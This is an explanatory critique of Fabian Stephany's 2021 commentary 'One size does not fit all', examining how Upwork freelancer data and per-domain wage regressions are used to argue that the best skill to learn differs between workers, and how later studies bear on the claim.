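# Fabian Stephany's "One size does not fit all": using online freelance data to decide what each worker should learn

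## What does the paper argue?

*One size does not fit all* is a short commentary on reskilling, or learning new skills because demand for old ones has changed. Fabian Stephany, a research lecturer in AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, published it in the journal *Big Data & Society* in April 2021. He argues that the value of learning a skill depends on what a worker already knows, and that data from the websites where freelancers sell their work can help show which skills would suit which workers.

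The commentary runs to five pages and contains no new dataset. Big Data & Society's *Call for Special Theme Proposals* (2020) set 3,000 words for a commentary and 10,000 for an original research article. Stephany takes the main evidence from two earlier works. K. A. Anderson's *Skill networks and measures of complex human capital* (2017) related freelancers' wages to their mix of skills, and Stephany's own preprint, *When Does it Pay Off to Learn a New Skill?* (2020), did something similar for individual programming languages. Readers who want to check a number have to go to the preprint. The commentary's only data chart, a map of skills, is a recoloured version of one in the preprint. Its caption gives the number of skill clusters as eight and then as seven, and lists eight.

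### Tasks, skills and platforms

Stephany agrees with economists such as David Autor that digital technology automates particular tasks more often than entire occupations. People have feared losing whole trades to machines since at least the Luddites, who destroyed textile machinery in early nineteenth-century England. But when only some tasks are automated, the occupation survives and workers have to learn new skills. Nurses, in an example from Stephany's preprint, have had to master several generations of electronic health records and diagnostic systems, and web developers have moved from Perl to PHP to Ruby to Python.

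Unemployment and labour shortages can exist side by side when the tasks that disappear and the tasks that replace them call for different skills. If a firm installs software that does its data entry, the clerks may lose their jobs while the firm searches for months for someone to maintain the software. Even if there are as many vacancies as jobseekers, the clerks cannot fill them. Stephany expects much of this mismatch to affect white-collar office work.

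An online labour platform is a website, such as Upwork, where clients hire freelancers for work delivered over the internet. Margaryan (2024), in *The duality of global online labour platforms*, distinguishes these sites from services like Uber, where the work is done in person, and distinguishes "microwork", such as tagging images, from complex work, such as graphic design. Microwork sites usually pay by the piece. Stephany's argument concerns sites like Upwork, which pays by the hour or when a project reaches a milestone. Some of the freelancers are self-employed, and others freelance alongside a regular job. The clients range from private individuals to Fortune 500 companies.

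The most complete data on freelancers in Europe comes from CrowdLearn, a project for Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training. For *Skills formation and skills matching in online platform work*, Lehdonvirta, Margaryan and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,001 freelancers in six countries and interviewed 77. The largest field was writing and translation (31%), then creative and multimedia work (28%). Only 12% worked in software. Lehdonvirta and Albert (2020) summarise the project in *How workers learn skills in the online platform economy*, and describe successful freelancers as highly educated people who already had significant experience of conventional jobs.

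### How workers learn

Stephany starts by arguing that national education systems change too slowly to keep up with the demand for skills, that large employers also struggle to keep their staff up to date, and that the COVID-19 pandemic squeezed company budgets just as the need for reskilling grew. He supports this with a handful of citations, including a book on American schooling and a McKinsey report, but does not measure how far schools lag behind. Lehdonvirta and Albert draw a rather different lesson from CrowdLearn. Freelancers mostly acquire their digital skills before they start platform work, and the researchers think the ability to plan and correct one's own learning also develops best before working life begins, so even self-taught freelancers owe a good deal to school.

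Stephany continues that workers have stopped waiting and now learn in small steps, when a job calls for it, from online courses, tutorials and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Some of the citations here are weak. Stephany cites Yin and colleagues (2018) for the preference for Stack Overflow, but their paper is about extracting matched pairs of code and ordinary language from the site, not about how people like to learn. The reference for the claim that independent IT professionals add skills closely related to the ones they have leads to a CrowdLearn literature review with the same title as the survey report. It is by Lehdonvirta, Margaryan and Davies (2019), who called research on the subject "very scarce".

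The survey supports Stephany's point about small steps. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that almost two thirds of the freelancers learned every day by working alone on their projects, and that 52% found a better way to do something by trial and error at least once a week. Courses mattered less than the commentary suggests. In the previous three months, 74% had taken no paid online course, webinar or tutorial, and more than half had taken no free one. Freelancers found the big online courses too long and too introductory. They wanted brief material on a specific skill, typically "within the domain in which they already work".

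That last phrase is a problem for the argument. Cross-skilling, its central practice, means learning a skill from a different domain than most of one's present skills. The freelancers in CrowdLearn mostly looked for new skills close to the ones they already had, so their habits are good evidence of incremental learning but rather poor evidence of cross-skilling.

It is also unclear whether freelancers would choose small steps if they had more time and money. Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling with Generative AI*, surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 about how they learn now. Many use chatbots to break a skill into pieces that fit around paid work, but not as their main source for learning, partly because they have to check the answers. The researchers describe a shift from learning as growth to "learning-as-survival", in which people learn whatever will sell immediately.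 The sample is small, but the findings suggest some caution about treating freelancers' choices as a model of far-sighted reskilling.

### Songs and skills

Stephany's main analogy is with the music industry. Download sites let listeners buy a single song without the rest of the album. Streaming services such as Spotify then let them combine songs by many artists for one price, which Stephany calls rebundling. He sees the same sequence in education, where providers first offered courses on single topics and companies such as Udacity later sold whole sets of courses for one fee. A person can now learn Python without a degree in informatics, then combine it with skills learned elsewhere and sell them together on a labour platform at one hourly rate. The main example is the data scientist, who combines programming, statistics and visualisation.

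As a picture of how skills come loose from degrees, this works well enough. I would not lean on it for anything about wages.

Stephany's comparison between freelancers' skills and songs on a streaming service is awkward in several ways. A subscriber pays the same whatever is on the playlist, but a freelancer's rate varies with the skills on offer, and that variation is what needs explaining. Listeners can add a song for free, while learning a skill can take months. Stephany's case also depends on skills making each other more valuable, which songs rarely do. Stephany remarks that rebundling turned streaming companies into superstar firms, so if labour platforms resemble Spotify, the gains might go to Upwork rather than to the freelancers.

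The commentary's evidence on pay comes mainly from Anderson, who found that freelancers with diverse skills earn more on average. The data scientist example adds little, because Stephany gives no wage figure for the role and chose a skill combination that had already succeeded, without discussing any that found no buyers.

Stephany calls the platforms "laboratories" of rebundling because freelancers there advertise combinations of skills that do not yet have a job title, and the sites record each combination with its price. In a plain-language summary, *What skills do we need in the workplace of the future?* (2021), Stephany compares freelancers' occupations to "containers" that they fill with skills they choose. The platform data therefore have a real advantage over official statistics, which file each person under one occupation and would miss most of that detail. But nobody on Upwork assigns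 skills to workers as an experimenter would, and the preprint's profiles all date from a single week in October 2020, so they show the skills freelancers already had but not how they learned new ones. Stephany also makes no comparison with ordinary job advertisements, so the idea that new combinations appear on the platforms first is plausible but untested in the commentary.

### Why the best skill differs from worker to worker

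Stephany argues that no skill is the best choice for everybody, because both the cost and the benefit of learning a skill depend on the skills a worker already has. His example, from the preprint, is that Python goes with higher pay than Java among data engineers but lower pay among 3D designers.

Stephany's conclusion follows only if the ranking of skills changes from one worker to the next. Suppose Python raised everyone's pay by more than any other skill did, but by different amounts. The benefit would then depend on the worker's skill bundle, as Stephany says, yet everyone should still learn Python, costs aside. The Python and Java example is the commentary's only evidence that the ranking changes.

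Stephany has less to say about the costs of learning a skill, which include hours of study, fees and paid work turned down. Someone who knows one programming language will find the next one easier, since the two share much of their logic. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, a 2025 paper, makes the general point that people learn skills in a sequence, such as algebra before calculus. That supports the idea that costs differ between workers, but Stephany's wage data don't measure those costs. The skill closest to what a worker knows is likely to have the lowest cost, but it may not bring the largest benefit, because Anderson's result favours variety. Stephany sensibly suggests a skill from a "different, but adjacent" domain, though he leaves open how far away is too far.

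Stephany therefore concludes that platform data could support automated, personal recommendations on what to learn next. With wage data alone, such a system could rank skills by their associated pay, but it could not determine whether that pay would be worth the effort for a particular learner.

### Do freelancers' habits carry over to employees?

Stephany writes about the global workforce, but the evidence on learning comes from people who already sell their work online, and they can adjust very quickly. Horton and Tambe (2025), in *The death of a technical skill*, studied what happened on one large platform after Apple announced in 2010 that its mobile devices would not support Adobe Flash, a popular toolset for building animations and games. According to a 2020 draft of the paper, job openings for Flash fell by more than 80% in five years, yet hourly wages for Flash work did not fall,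 because developers left early for other skills and newcomers stayed away. Younger developers with a second skill to fall back on moved fastest, while older ones seem to have lost both wages and hours.

This is a nearly ideal case of freelancers reskilling themselves, but it also shows why they are an uncertain guide to other workers. Horton and Tambe point out that freelancers on short projects have little to lose in knowledge that only one firm values, or in pay above what other firms would offer. An employee dismissed after twenty years may lose both, and learning a new skill doesn't restore either. Many freelancers can also afford to experiment. Cedefop reports that 44% of those in the CrowdLearn survey were happy to have platform work as a second source of income, whereas a dismissed employee has usually lost their main one.

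The survey by Lehdonvirta and colleagues also has a selection problem, because it covered people who had already worked through a platform. Beginners told them how hard it is to get started without reviews from earlier clients, and people who learned a skill, found no clients and gave up are presumably missing from the sample. The clerical and data-entry freelancers, who most resemble the office workers in Stephany's account of automation, also differed from the rest. More than half were still building basic computer literacy at least weekly, and over 40% had recently spent time learning how to win work on the platform at all.

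*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, studies jobseekers in the ordinary labour market. Using records of 1.9 million spells of government-funded training in the United States between 2012 and 2024, it compares trainees with similar jobseekers who received only help with their search. Common AI-exposed occupations among the trainees included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette in 2025. For people from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. These workers therefore benefited from organised courses and a change of occupation, whereas a freelancer might watch a tutorial to finish a project.

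Some employees exposed to AI are closer to the freelancers. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) rates 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job, and finds that workers in the more exposed occupations tend to be better able to adapt. A dismissed software developer or translator with savings and a second skill could probably learn in much the same way as the CrowdLearn freelancers. This is much less likely for an office clerk, and administrative work is one of the areas where Stephany expects automation to have the greatest impact.

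## How is a skill's value to a particular worker calculated, and what was found?

Stephany's estimates come from a preprint that changed a good deal between its first version, in October 2020, and its fourth, in February 2021, though the method stayed much the same. Stephany sorts skills into domains, compares what freelancers with and without a given skill charge, and then repeats the comparison within each domain to see whether the difference in rates changes.

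### From profiles to skill domains

Stephany collected freelancers' profiles from Upwork. Each profile lists a person's country, past earnings, skills and asking wage, which is the hourly rate they advertise and may differ from what clients pay. He linked two skills whenever the same person listed both, and gave the link more weight when more people listed the pair. The resulting skill network contains thousands of skills.

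The approach comes from Katharine Anderson, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, who drew a similar network from a freelance website, linking two skills if one worker had both or one job required both. Anderson found that workers with diverse skills earn more, and divided them into two types. Jacks-of-all-trades use their skills on separate jobs, while "synergistic" workers have skills that clients want together. The synergistic workers earned more on average. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *New tool can help job searchers better position themselves in market* (2017), gives the example that a software developer who can also design may be more valuable than one who can translate Russian.

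Advice to "be diverse" gives workers little help in choosing which skills to learn, so Stephany added a wage estimate for individual skills, calculated separately for each domain. His links between skills come only from workers' profiles, so they show which skills freelancers offer together but not whether any client has asked for both.

To find the domains, Stephany used the Louvain algorithm, a standard way of dividing a network into groups. It looks for a division in which the links inside groups are heavier than chance would produce. For two skills, the weight expected by chance is the product of their total link weights, divided by twice the weight of all links in the network. The algorithm starts with every skill in a group of its own and moves skills one at a time into whichever neighbouring group improves the overall score most. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single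 point and starts again. (Stephany (2020), in *Does it Pay Off to Learn a New Skill?*, the October version, describes the algorithm as minimising the number of links that cross each other, which is a goal for drawing a network rather than for dividing it.)

The domains come from the data instead of an official list of occupations, but their boundaries are not very firm. The October version found seven: software and technology, admin and support, translation and writing, legal, 3D design, graphic design, and audio design. The commentary's map has the same number of skills but includes an eighth domain, data engineering. The Louvain algorithm can group the same network differently depending on the order in which it visits the points. The extra domain matters because Stephany's Python and Java example compares data engineers with 3D designers, and the October version had no data engineering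 domain.

Each freelancer is then placed in the domain where they have the most skills. For example, someone with four software skills, three graphic design skills and three writing skills counts as a software worker, even though six of their ten skills are in other domains.

It is important to compare workers within similar domains, because rates differ widely between them. In the October version, the median asking wage was $20 an hour in admin and support, $30 in software and technology, and $100 in legal work. A skill common among lawyers would therefore look valuable in the full sample even if it did not raise their rates.

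### The two wage equations

In the February version, Stephany estimates this equation for all freelancers:

wageᵢ = β₀ + β₁ countryᵢ + β₂ log(earnedᵢ) + β₃ domainsᵢ + β₄ skillᵢⱼ + eᵢ

The left side is the asking wage of freelancer *i*. The right side includes the freelancer's country, the logarithm of their past earnings, the number of domains their skills come from, and a term that equals 1 if they list skill *j* and 0 if they do not. The last term, eᵢ, is the part of the asking wage that the other terms do not explain. Each skill has its own β₄, which is the difference in asking wage between people with and without the skill after controlling for the other factors.

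The second equation is the same, but covers only the freelancers *k* in one domain:

wageₖ = β₀ + β₁ countryₖ + β₂ log(earnedₖ) + β₃ domainsₖ + β₄ skillₖⱼ + eₖ

All the coefficients can now take new values, but Stephany is interested in β₄. If Python's β₄ is large among data engineers and close to zero among 3D designers, he concludes that Python complements the data engineers' skills but not the designers' skills.

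Suppose eight freelancers come from the same country and have the same past earnings and the same number of domains, so that those within each domain differ only in whether they know Python.

| Invented data | Asking wages without Python | Asking wages with Python | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineers | $30, $34 | $44, $48 | +$14 |
| 3D designers | $38, $42 | $39, $41 | $0 |
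| All eight | average $36 | average $43 | +$7 |

The first equation would put Python's value at $7 an hour, or 19%, for everybody, which is wrong for both data engineers and designers. The second would show a gain of $14 an hour for data engineers and none for designers, which is the kind of difference Stephany was looking for.

β₄ may not capture the whole predicted gain from learning a skill, because the equation also counts a worker's skill domains. If a 3D designer with no programming skills learns Java, the Java term changes from 0 to 1 and the number of domains rises by one, so the predicted gain is β₃ + β₄. A designer who already lists another skill from Java's domain would gain only β₄. The percentages for single languages reflect β₄ alone, so if diversity pays, as the February abstract reports, they leave out part of the predicted gain from cross-skilling.

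### What the two versions found

Between October and February, Stephany tripled the sample, narrowed the list of skills with a wage estimate to programming languages, and added the number of domains to the equations. In October he had examined skill diversity only by comparing wage distributions. Freelancers with skills from more domains asked for higher pay, and the difference was clearest among those who charged the most.

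| | October 2020 | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 4,810 | 14,790 |
| Skills in the network | 3,525 | 3,480 |
| Skills with a wage estimate | 30 popular skills | 13 programming languages |
| Python, all freelancers | +120% | +23% |
| Other estimates, all freelancers | Voice Talent +240%, Copywriting +66% | C++ +52%, Java negative |
| Python, 3D designers | no gain | no gain |
| Language that pays for 3D designers | JavaScript, over +200% | Java, over +100% |

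Python's estimated value fell to about a fifth of what it had been. The larger sample may explain some of the fall, but Stephany also changed the equation and the list of skills, so comparing the two versions does not show how much. The network has fewer distinct skills even though three times as many freelancers would normally list more, so he probably changed how he selected or cleaned the profiles too. A footnote in the February version still gives the old count of 4,810, with collection dates of 4 to 10 October 2020, so it is unclear when he collected the rest.

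The result for 3D designers matters most because the commentary's Python and Java example depends on it. In both versions, Python added nothing for 3D designers and another language added a great deal, but the versions differ on whether that language was Java or JavaScript. These are different languages, and JavaScript has the more obvious use for a 3D designer, who can use it to put interactive models on web pages. The February text mentions both languages in its discussion of 3D designers, so it is hard to tell whether the finding changed or only the label.

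The commentary includes both the figure of 3,525 skills from the October version and the Java example from the February version. Two more revisions appeared between those versions, on 28 October and 11 November 2020, and the commentary does not identify which version it draws on. The example is worth checking against at least the February text before quoting it.

### Estimates from small groups

Dividing the freelancers by domain makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer people in it. The number of people in a domain who have the skill limits the precision, and that number may be tiny for an unusual combination of domain and skill. The October text does not include the number of 3D designers who listed JavaScript.

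In the invented example, if one of the two designers with Python asked for $120 an hour instead of $41, Python's value to designers would rise from zero to 99%. Such a rate would not be exceptional on Upwork, where Stephany found asking wages from $3.75 to $495 an hour within software and technology alone.

Some of the October results seem to come from a few such people. Copywriting supposedly added more than 600% of the average wage in graphic design, though the paper's conclusion attributes this finding to 3D design and describes copywriting there as about ten times as valuable as it is to the average worker. Stephany also estimated the value of 80 skills from profiles found by searching for "Artificial Intelligence". The most profitable were writing sales letters and other sales copy, and freelancers with one of these skills asked for up to eleven times as much as the average worker. At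 the software median of $30, that would be $330 an hour. It is much more plausible that a handful of expensive consultants mentioned sales writing on their profiles than that learning to write sales letters raises rates this much.

The number of comparisons makes this worse. The October version says in one place that its estimates cover 30 skills in six domains, and in another that they cover 21 skills in eight "scenarios", which makes 180 or 168 estimates. If no skill had any effect on pay, eight or nine of them would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The text mentions no correction for this. In the full sample, only four of the 30 skills had a significant positive estimate: Voice Talent, Python, Audio Editing and Copywriting. The chart for AI showed only the positive estimates, significant or not. The most striking figures picked from a large set of noisy estimates are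 usually too high, and a larger sample usually brings them down. The fall from over 200% to over 100% for 3D designers is at least consistent with that.

Stephany ran separate regressions for each domain and compared the results by eye, which doesn't establish that the estimates differ significantly between domains. If Python's estimate is significant among data engineers but not among 3D designers, the second group may simply be too small to show an effect. A direct test would put both groups into one regression and add a term for having Python *and* being a 3D designer. To establish that the ranking of Java and Python reverses, the test would have to show that the gap between their estimates differs between the two groups.

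The general idea is still plausible, since I would expect Python to be worth different amounts to a data engineer and a 3D designer. But I would treat the individual percentages, especially those within domains, as illustrations of the method and not as advice on what to learn. *What is the Price of a Skill?* (Stephany and Teutloff, 2022) later applied a related method to 962 skills.

### Does learning the skill raise pay?

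The data compare freelancers who have a skill with those who do not, so they do not directly show when it pays off to *learn* one, which is the question in the preprint's title. Freelancers who know C++ may also have more experience, better degrees or better English, and might ask for high rates without it. Country and past earnings capture some of these differences. The equations omit education, years of experience and gender, although Stephany notes that researchers can infer gender from the forenames in the platform data.

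The negative estimates show most clearly why it is difficult to treat these figures as the effects of learning a skill. In October only ten of the 30 popular skills had a positive estimate, and in February Java's was negative overall. It is more plausible that freelancers who list skills without positive estimates tend to do lower-paid kinds of work, or face more competition, than that learning those skills lowers their rates or has no effect. The same kind of selection could also account for part of Python's positive estimate.

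Including past earnings may even hide some of a skill's real effect. If Python has been raising someone's rate for five years, their past earnings already reflect it, so comparing them with people who earned the same amount will understate Python's effect. The bias could therefore go in either direction, and the data cannot show which.

Asking wages also add uncertainty because they can differ from what freelancers are paid. A newcomer can advertise $100 an hour and never find a client, while an established freelancer may accept less than the advertised rate to get a long project. If people who add a fashionable skill raise their asking wage in the hope of earning more, the increase will appear in the regression as a return to the skill, even if no client pays it.

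The commentary is inconsistent about whether learning a skill raises wages. At one point it cautiously describes a new skill as "related to higher asking wages", but in the Python example it says that learning the language increases wages. It also cites the preprint when recommending a continuous analysis of how skills and pay change over time, but the preprint lists that analysis as future work. Following the same workers before and after they learn a skill would control for fixed differences between them, such as schooling. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany, 2026) has since used data that track 2.4 million American workers over time.

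### Distance between skills, and the cost of learning

Stephany cites the preprint as evidence that skills from an adjacent domain are valuable, but its equations do not measure how close domains are. They count how many domains a person's skills come from, so a graphic designer gains one domain by adding either 3D modelling or contract law. The network contains information about distance, since some domains share many links and others very few, but Stephany uses the network only to sort skills into domains.

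Estimates within domains do not settle whether adjacency matters either. The October version says Python and Russian translation should have little synergy, yet a caption in the same paper lists translation and writing among the bundles to which skills like copywriting or Python add the most value. Stephany could have tested adjacency by measuring the distance between each new skill and the rest of a worker's bundle and including it in the wage equation. If he is right, pay should rise with distance up to some point and then fall.

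Distance probably matters even more for how long a skill takes to learn, but neither the preprint nor the commentary gives hours of study for any skill or kind of worker.

The time needed to learn a skill can easily determine whether it is worth learning. In the invented example, Python adds $7 an hour, so a freelancer who now charges $36 an hour and sells 500 hours a year would earn an extra $3,500 annually. If learning Python takes 300 hours that the freelancer could otherwise have sold, it costs $10,800 in lost income, which takes just over three years to recover. Someone who already programs and needs only 100 hours would recover the cost in about a year, even though the wage equation gives both freelancers the same $7 gain.

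## Have later studies borne the claim out?

Later studies support the idea that a skill's value varies with the worker's other skills, but give less support to the idea that each worker needs different advice. The main study is *What is the Price of a Skill?*, which Stephany and Teutloff published in *Research Policy* in 2024. Stephany also co-wrote the largest study since then, so much of the evidence comes from the person who made the claim.

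### Pricing 962 skills

Stephany and Teutloff used data on 49,884 projects that 25,170 freelancers in the United States completed between 2014 and 2022 on a platform that asked not to be named. The data record what clients paid per hour, so the doubt about asking wages does not apply. They linked two skills when the same project used both, and estimated the monetary value of each of the 962 skills that appeared in at least 20 projects.

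As in the preprint, each skill has its own regression. An earlier draft gives the equation as:

log(wageₖ) = β₀ + β₁ yearₖ + β₂ occupationₖ + β₃ experienceₖ + β₄ skillₖⱼ + eₖ

Here *k* is a project, experience is the number of projects the freelancer has already completed, and β₄ is again the term for skill *j*. The last working-paper version, from September 2023, also controls for location. The number of past projects is a better control than past earnings, which the preprint used.

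The appendix mislabels its results as "USD/h". Because the wage is in logarithms, exp(β₄) is a multiplier. Deep learning's 1.31 means 31% more pay, not $1.31 an hour, and data entry's 0.65 means 35% less. The abstract's figure, that AI skills raise wages by 21% on average, fits this reading, since the multipliers of the 17 AI skills in the appendix average 1.23.

| Skill | Difference in average pay | After controls | Preprint, February 2021 |
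|---|---|---|---|
| Python | +49% | +8% | +23% |
| Java | +29% | +5% | negative |
| C++ | +4% | +6% | +52% |
| Machine learning | +101% | +50% | no estimate |
| Contract law | +128% | +34% | no estimate |
| Data entry | −54% | −35% | no estimate |

Comparing similar projects shrinks Python's wage difference from 49% to 8%, so most of the raw difference comes from the kind of work people use Python for. C++ stood out among languages in the preprint but not in the newer data. The two datasets cover different people and different kinds of wage, so the newer figures don't prove the older ones wrong, but they add to the doubts about them.

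The 21% figure for AI skills also needs careful reading, because the group includes cloud computing, general "analytics", Java and C++. Figures for individual skills range from 5% below average pay for image processing to 50% above it for machine learning. They describe people who built AI systems or worked with data up to 2022, and provide little evidence of what somebody would gain from learning to use a chatbot.

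### What makes one skill worth more than another

Stephany and Teutloff then tried to explain why some skills have higher premiums than others. They started with supply, the number of workers who have the skill, and demand, the number of projects that ask for it. To these they added three measures of complementarity, all based on a skill's neighbours in the network:

- **Number:** how many other skills freelancers combine it with.
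- **Diversity:** how widely those skills spread across different types of work.
- **Value:** how high the premiums of its closest neighbours are.

The third measure could easily become circular. If Python and machine learning appear in the same expensive projects, those projects raise both premiums, and each premium will seem to predict the other. Stephany and Teutloff therefore remove the part of a neighbour's premium that comes from shared projects. They found that a skill's three closest neighbours predicted its value best. The adjustment may not remove all of the circularity, because a freelancer who charges $100 an hour for one project will probably charge about the same for the next, even if it requires different skills.

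Supply and demand alone give an adjusted R² of 0.05, so they account for about 5% of the variation in premiums between skills. The full model reaches 0.46, which supports the idea that skills are worth more when combined with the right other skills. But some forms of complementarity may matter more than others. In the earlier draft, which used a different measure of skill value, adding skill domains raised the figure from 0.14 to 0.37, but then adding the number of neighbours did not change it.

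Stephany and Teutloff misread one of their own results and overstate the effect of competition on a skill's premium about a hundredfold. They write that a 1% increase in the number of workers with a skill lowers its premium by 27 percentage points, which would mean that 4% more Python programmers would eliminate a premium of 100%. The coefficient is −0.27, but it applies to the natural logarithm of the number of workers, so a 1% increase lowers the premium by only about 0.27 percentage points (−0.27 × ln(1.01)). Doubling the number of workers would lower it by about 19 points. The direction of the effect is as expected.

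None of this yet tests the 2021 claim. The regression compares 962 skills using one average price for each, so a model could fit those prices perfectly even if each skill were worth the same to every worker.

### Does the best skill depend on the worker?

Stephany and Teutloff estimated premiums separately for the workers in each domain, as Stephany had done in the preprint. Most skills are worth more to workers from other domains. Software skills, for example, are worth about seven times as much to marketing workers as to technology workers.

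This is better evidence than the preprint had, because it rests on actual pay and averages over many skills. But the factor of seven may make the difference look larger than it is. Almost every technology project involves some software skill, so one more does little to set a project apart, and the premium in technology is bound to be small. If that premium were 2%, a premium of 14% in marketing would be seven times as large. The marketing projects that call for software may also be a different sort of job, such as building a sales dashboard, which would pay well whoever did it.

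Software, finance and legal skills have positive premiums in nearly every group of workers, which weakens the case for personal advice. The size of the premium varies between groups, but learning some software would be sensible advice for most workers. Personal data could still help them choose *which* software skill to learn, but that requires estimates for individual skills within each group, and 20 projects are too few to estimate a skill's premium in each of seven groups.

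Legal skills show why a high premium is not always a recommendation. Ten of the 20 skills with the largest raw pay differences in the earlier draft are legal ones, including patent law and employment law. A graphic designer cannot pick up patent law from a few tutorials and start selling it, and Stephany and Teutloff themselves suspect that degrees and certificates explain much of what clients pay for legal work. (The later version puts business coaching at the top of the list, with exactly the figures that the draft gave for intellectual property law, so it seems to have the wrong label.)

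The study does not retest the commentary's main example. Its appendix gives one overall premium for Java, with no separate figures by type of worker. Its seven domains also have no category for data engineers or 3D designers, the two groups Stephany compared in 2021. It is still uncertain whether Java is better than Python for 3D designers.

### Near skills or distant ones?

In the earlier draft, Stephany and Teutloff expected closely related skills to be the most beneficial and easiest to combine, and concluded that skills are often most valuable alongside similar ones. In the September 2023 abstract, they instead concluded that most skills are worth most in combination with skills of a different type. They had changed how they measured a skill's value between the two versions, so the result may depend on the method.

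Even the later result does not support learning the most distant skills possible. It compares skills inside a worker's domain with skills outside it, and domains are a crude measure of distance. On the draft's skill map, creative writing is next to the design skills and far from French translation, although French translation is also in the writing domain. A creative writer who learns design therefore leaves the domain but moves a shorter distance on the map than one who learns French translation. Similarly, motion graphics is much closer to technical drafting than to music composition, although motion graphics and music composition are both audio and video skills.

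Stephany advised workers in 2021 to choose a skill from a different but adjacent domain. The comparison supports choosing a different domain, but the advice to choose an adjacent one remains untested, and the evidence still leaves out learning costs.

### Are freelancers too unusual?

Online freelancers are a small part of the workforce, and the data include no nurses or electricians. Stephany and Teutloff reply that hard skills, such as programming languages, combine in much the same way elsewhere, and that others could apply the method to job advertisements or career sites.

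The reply is reasonable about which skills a job requires, since a data analyst needs both statistics and a programming language whether the employer is a bank or a client on a platform. But the claim is about pay, and employers do not usually set salaries one skill at a time. If a payroll clerk learns Python, a client might pay extra for it on the next project, while the clerk's employer might not use it at all. Stephany and Teutloff also acknowledge that the exact premiums may not transfer to other settings.

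A newer study by Carpanelli and colleagues, one of whom also works at LinkedIn's research institute, covers ordinary workers. It uses American workers' LinkedIn profiles to build a network of 16,753 skills in 12 domains. Marketing, finance, law and software appear much as they do on the freelance platform, which fits the reply about hard skills. Healthcare, manufacturing and public safety have no equivalent on that platform. In the network, Python appears alongside sales or management far less often than expected by chance. Software skills may be worth so much to marketing freelancers partly because few people combine the two, but the rarity could equally mean that few employers have a use for the combination.

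Carpanelli and colleagues measured skills in 2020–2022 and careers in 2023–2025, so they could see what happened to people afterwards. Their measure of diversity is the effective number of domains in a worker's profile. Someone with nine skills spread evenly over three domains scores 3, while someone with eight skills in one domain and one in each of two others scores about 1.9. Specialisation is high when a worker's skills are advanced ones that few other skills build on. These are the differences associated with one standard deviation more of each, after controls that include the number of skills listed:

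| Outcome | More specialised | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Typical wage of occupation (log) | +0.160 | −0.241 |
| Promotion | no clear difference | +0.2 percentage points |
| Move to an occupation less exposed to AI | no clear difference | +0.1 percentage points |
| Adding an AI skill | +0.1 percentage points | −0.03 percentage points |
| New skills added | +0.16 | +0.22 |

The wage result goes against Anderson's finding that diverse freelancers earn more, but doesn't directly contradict it, because the LinkedIn data don't include individual earnings. The researchers used the national median wage for each person's occupation, so a designer who earns double by knowing Python is assigned the same wage as one who doesn't. The wage variable also looks odd, because the charts show average log wages of roughly 5.5 to 7.25, while the natural logarithm of a $50,000 salary is 10.8. The direction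 of the result may be informative, but its size probably isn't.

Diversity is associated with promotion and with moves into less exposed work, as one would expect from Stephany's argument. But the differences are tiny, and with 1.6 million people in the regressions, even tiny differences are statistically significant.

The main result Carpanelli and colleagues report is that workers close to the "diversity frontier" adapt best. Closeness to the frontier measures how diverse a worker is compared with the most diverse worker at the same level of specialisation. Its coefficients for promotion, wages and new skills are all between six and seven times those for ordinary diversity. That suggests a difference in units, with the frontier score running from 0 to 1 and the diversity score in standard deviations, so the larger coefficients are poor evidence of a stronger relationship. Carpanelli and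 colleagues also write that workers near the frontier are especially likely to add AI skills, but the coefficient in their main table is negative. The positive pattern comes from simple averages without the controls.

### How long does a skill keep its price?

Stephany and Teutloff hope that platform data can provide "far-sighted" suggestions, but their own figures show why this is difficult. Between 2015–2018 and 2019–2022, Python's premium rose and Java's fell. In the earlier draft, the two languages started with about the same premium, so a freelancer consulting the data then would have had no reason to prefer either. Demand for Python grew faster than the number of people offering it, but this explanation was available only afterwards.

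The draft also gave each skill a probability of automation, taken from older estimates for whole occupations. It put contract law at 93% and Spanish–English translation at 44%, and described writing and design skills as poorly paid but at low risk. ChatGPT appeared after the draft, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), summarising later research, reports falling demand for writing and translation and a 17% drop in postings for image creation. The September 2023 version of the skills paper replaced the automation probabilities with a measure of exposure to AI, which does not predict whether AI will replace a skill or make it more useful.

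More recent counts point the same way. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the data firm Vollna found Upwork postings in 2025 fell by 32% in writing, 20% in translation and 27% in IT and networking. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, so AI may not explain the whole decline in any one of them. Still, the fall in IT postings is a reason not to assume that technical skills are a safe choice.

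Some of the demand remained. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which the remaining jobs in exposed categories were more complex and better paid. A rising average can mislead somebody deciding what to learn. If clients stop posting $50 jobs and keep posting $500 ones, the skill's average price goes up even though no freelancer has had a raise.

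People who have just learned the skill are the most likely to lose from this. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Teutloff and other colleagues found in 2025 that demand rose for skilled workers in fields that AI complements, such as machine learning, but fell for novices in the same fields. The problem seems to have continued, since 虎嗅网's article reports that entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Under these conditions, a wage premium estimated from established freelancers is a poor guide to what a beginner can expect.

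Experience does not fully protect freelancers either. According to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), earlier research found that top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations fared no better than the rest. This is compatible with Teutloff's result, because a high rating doesn't change the kind of work a translator does. The kind of work people do seems to matter at least as much as how good they are at it.

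Stephany's idea of rebundling has held up rather better. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), researchers at OpenAI and Upwork found that AI-related postings combine tasks that clients seldom requested together before generative AI. Fixed-price budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for other work in the same subcategory and month. This fits his view that new combinations of skills appear early on freelance platforms.

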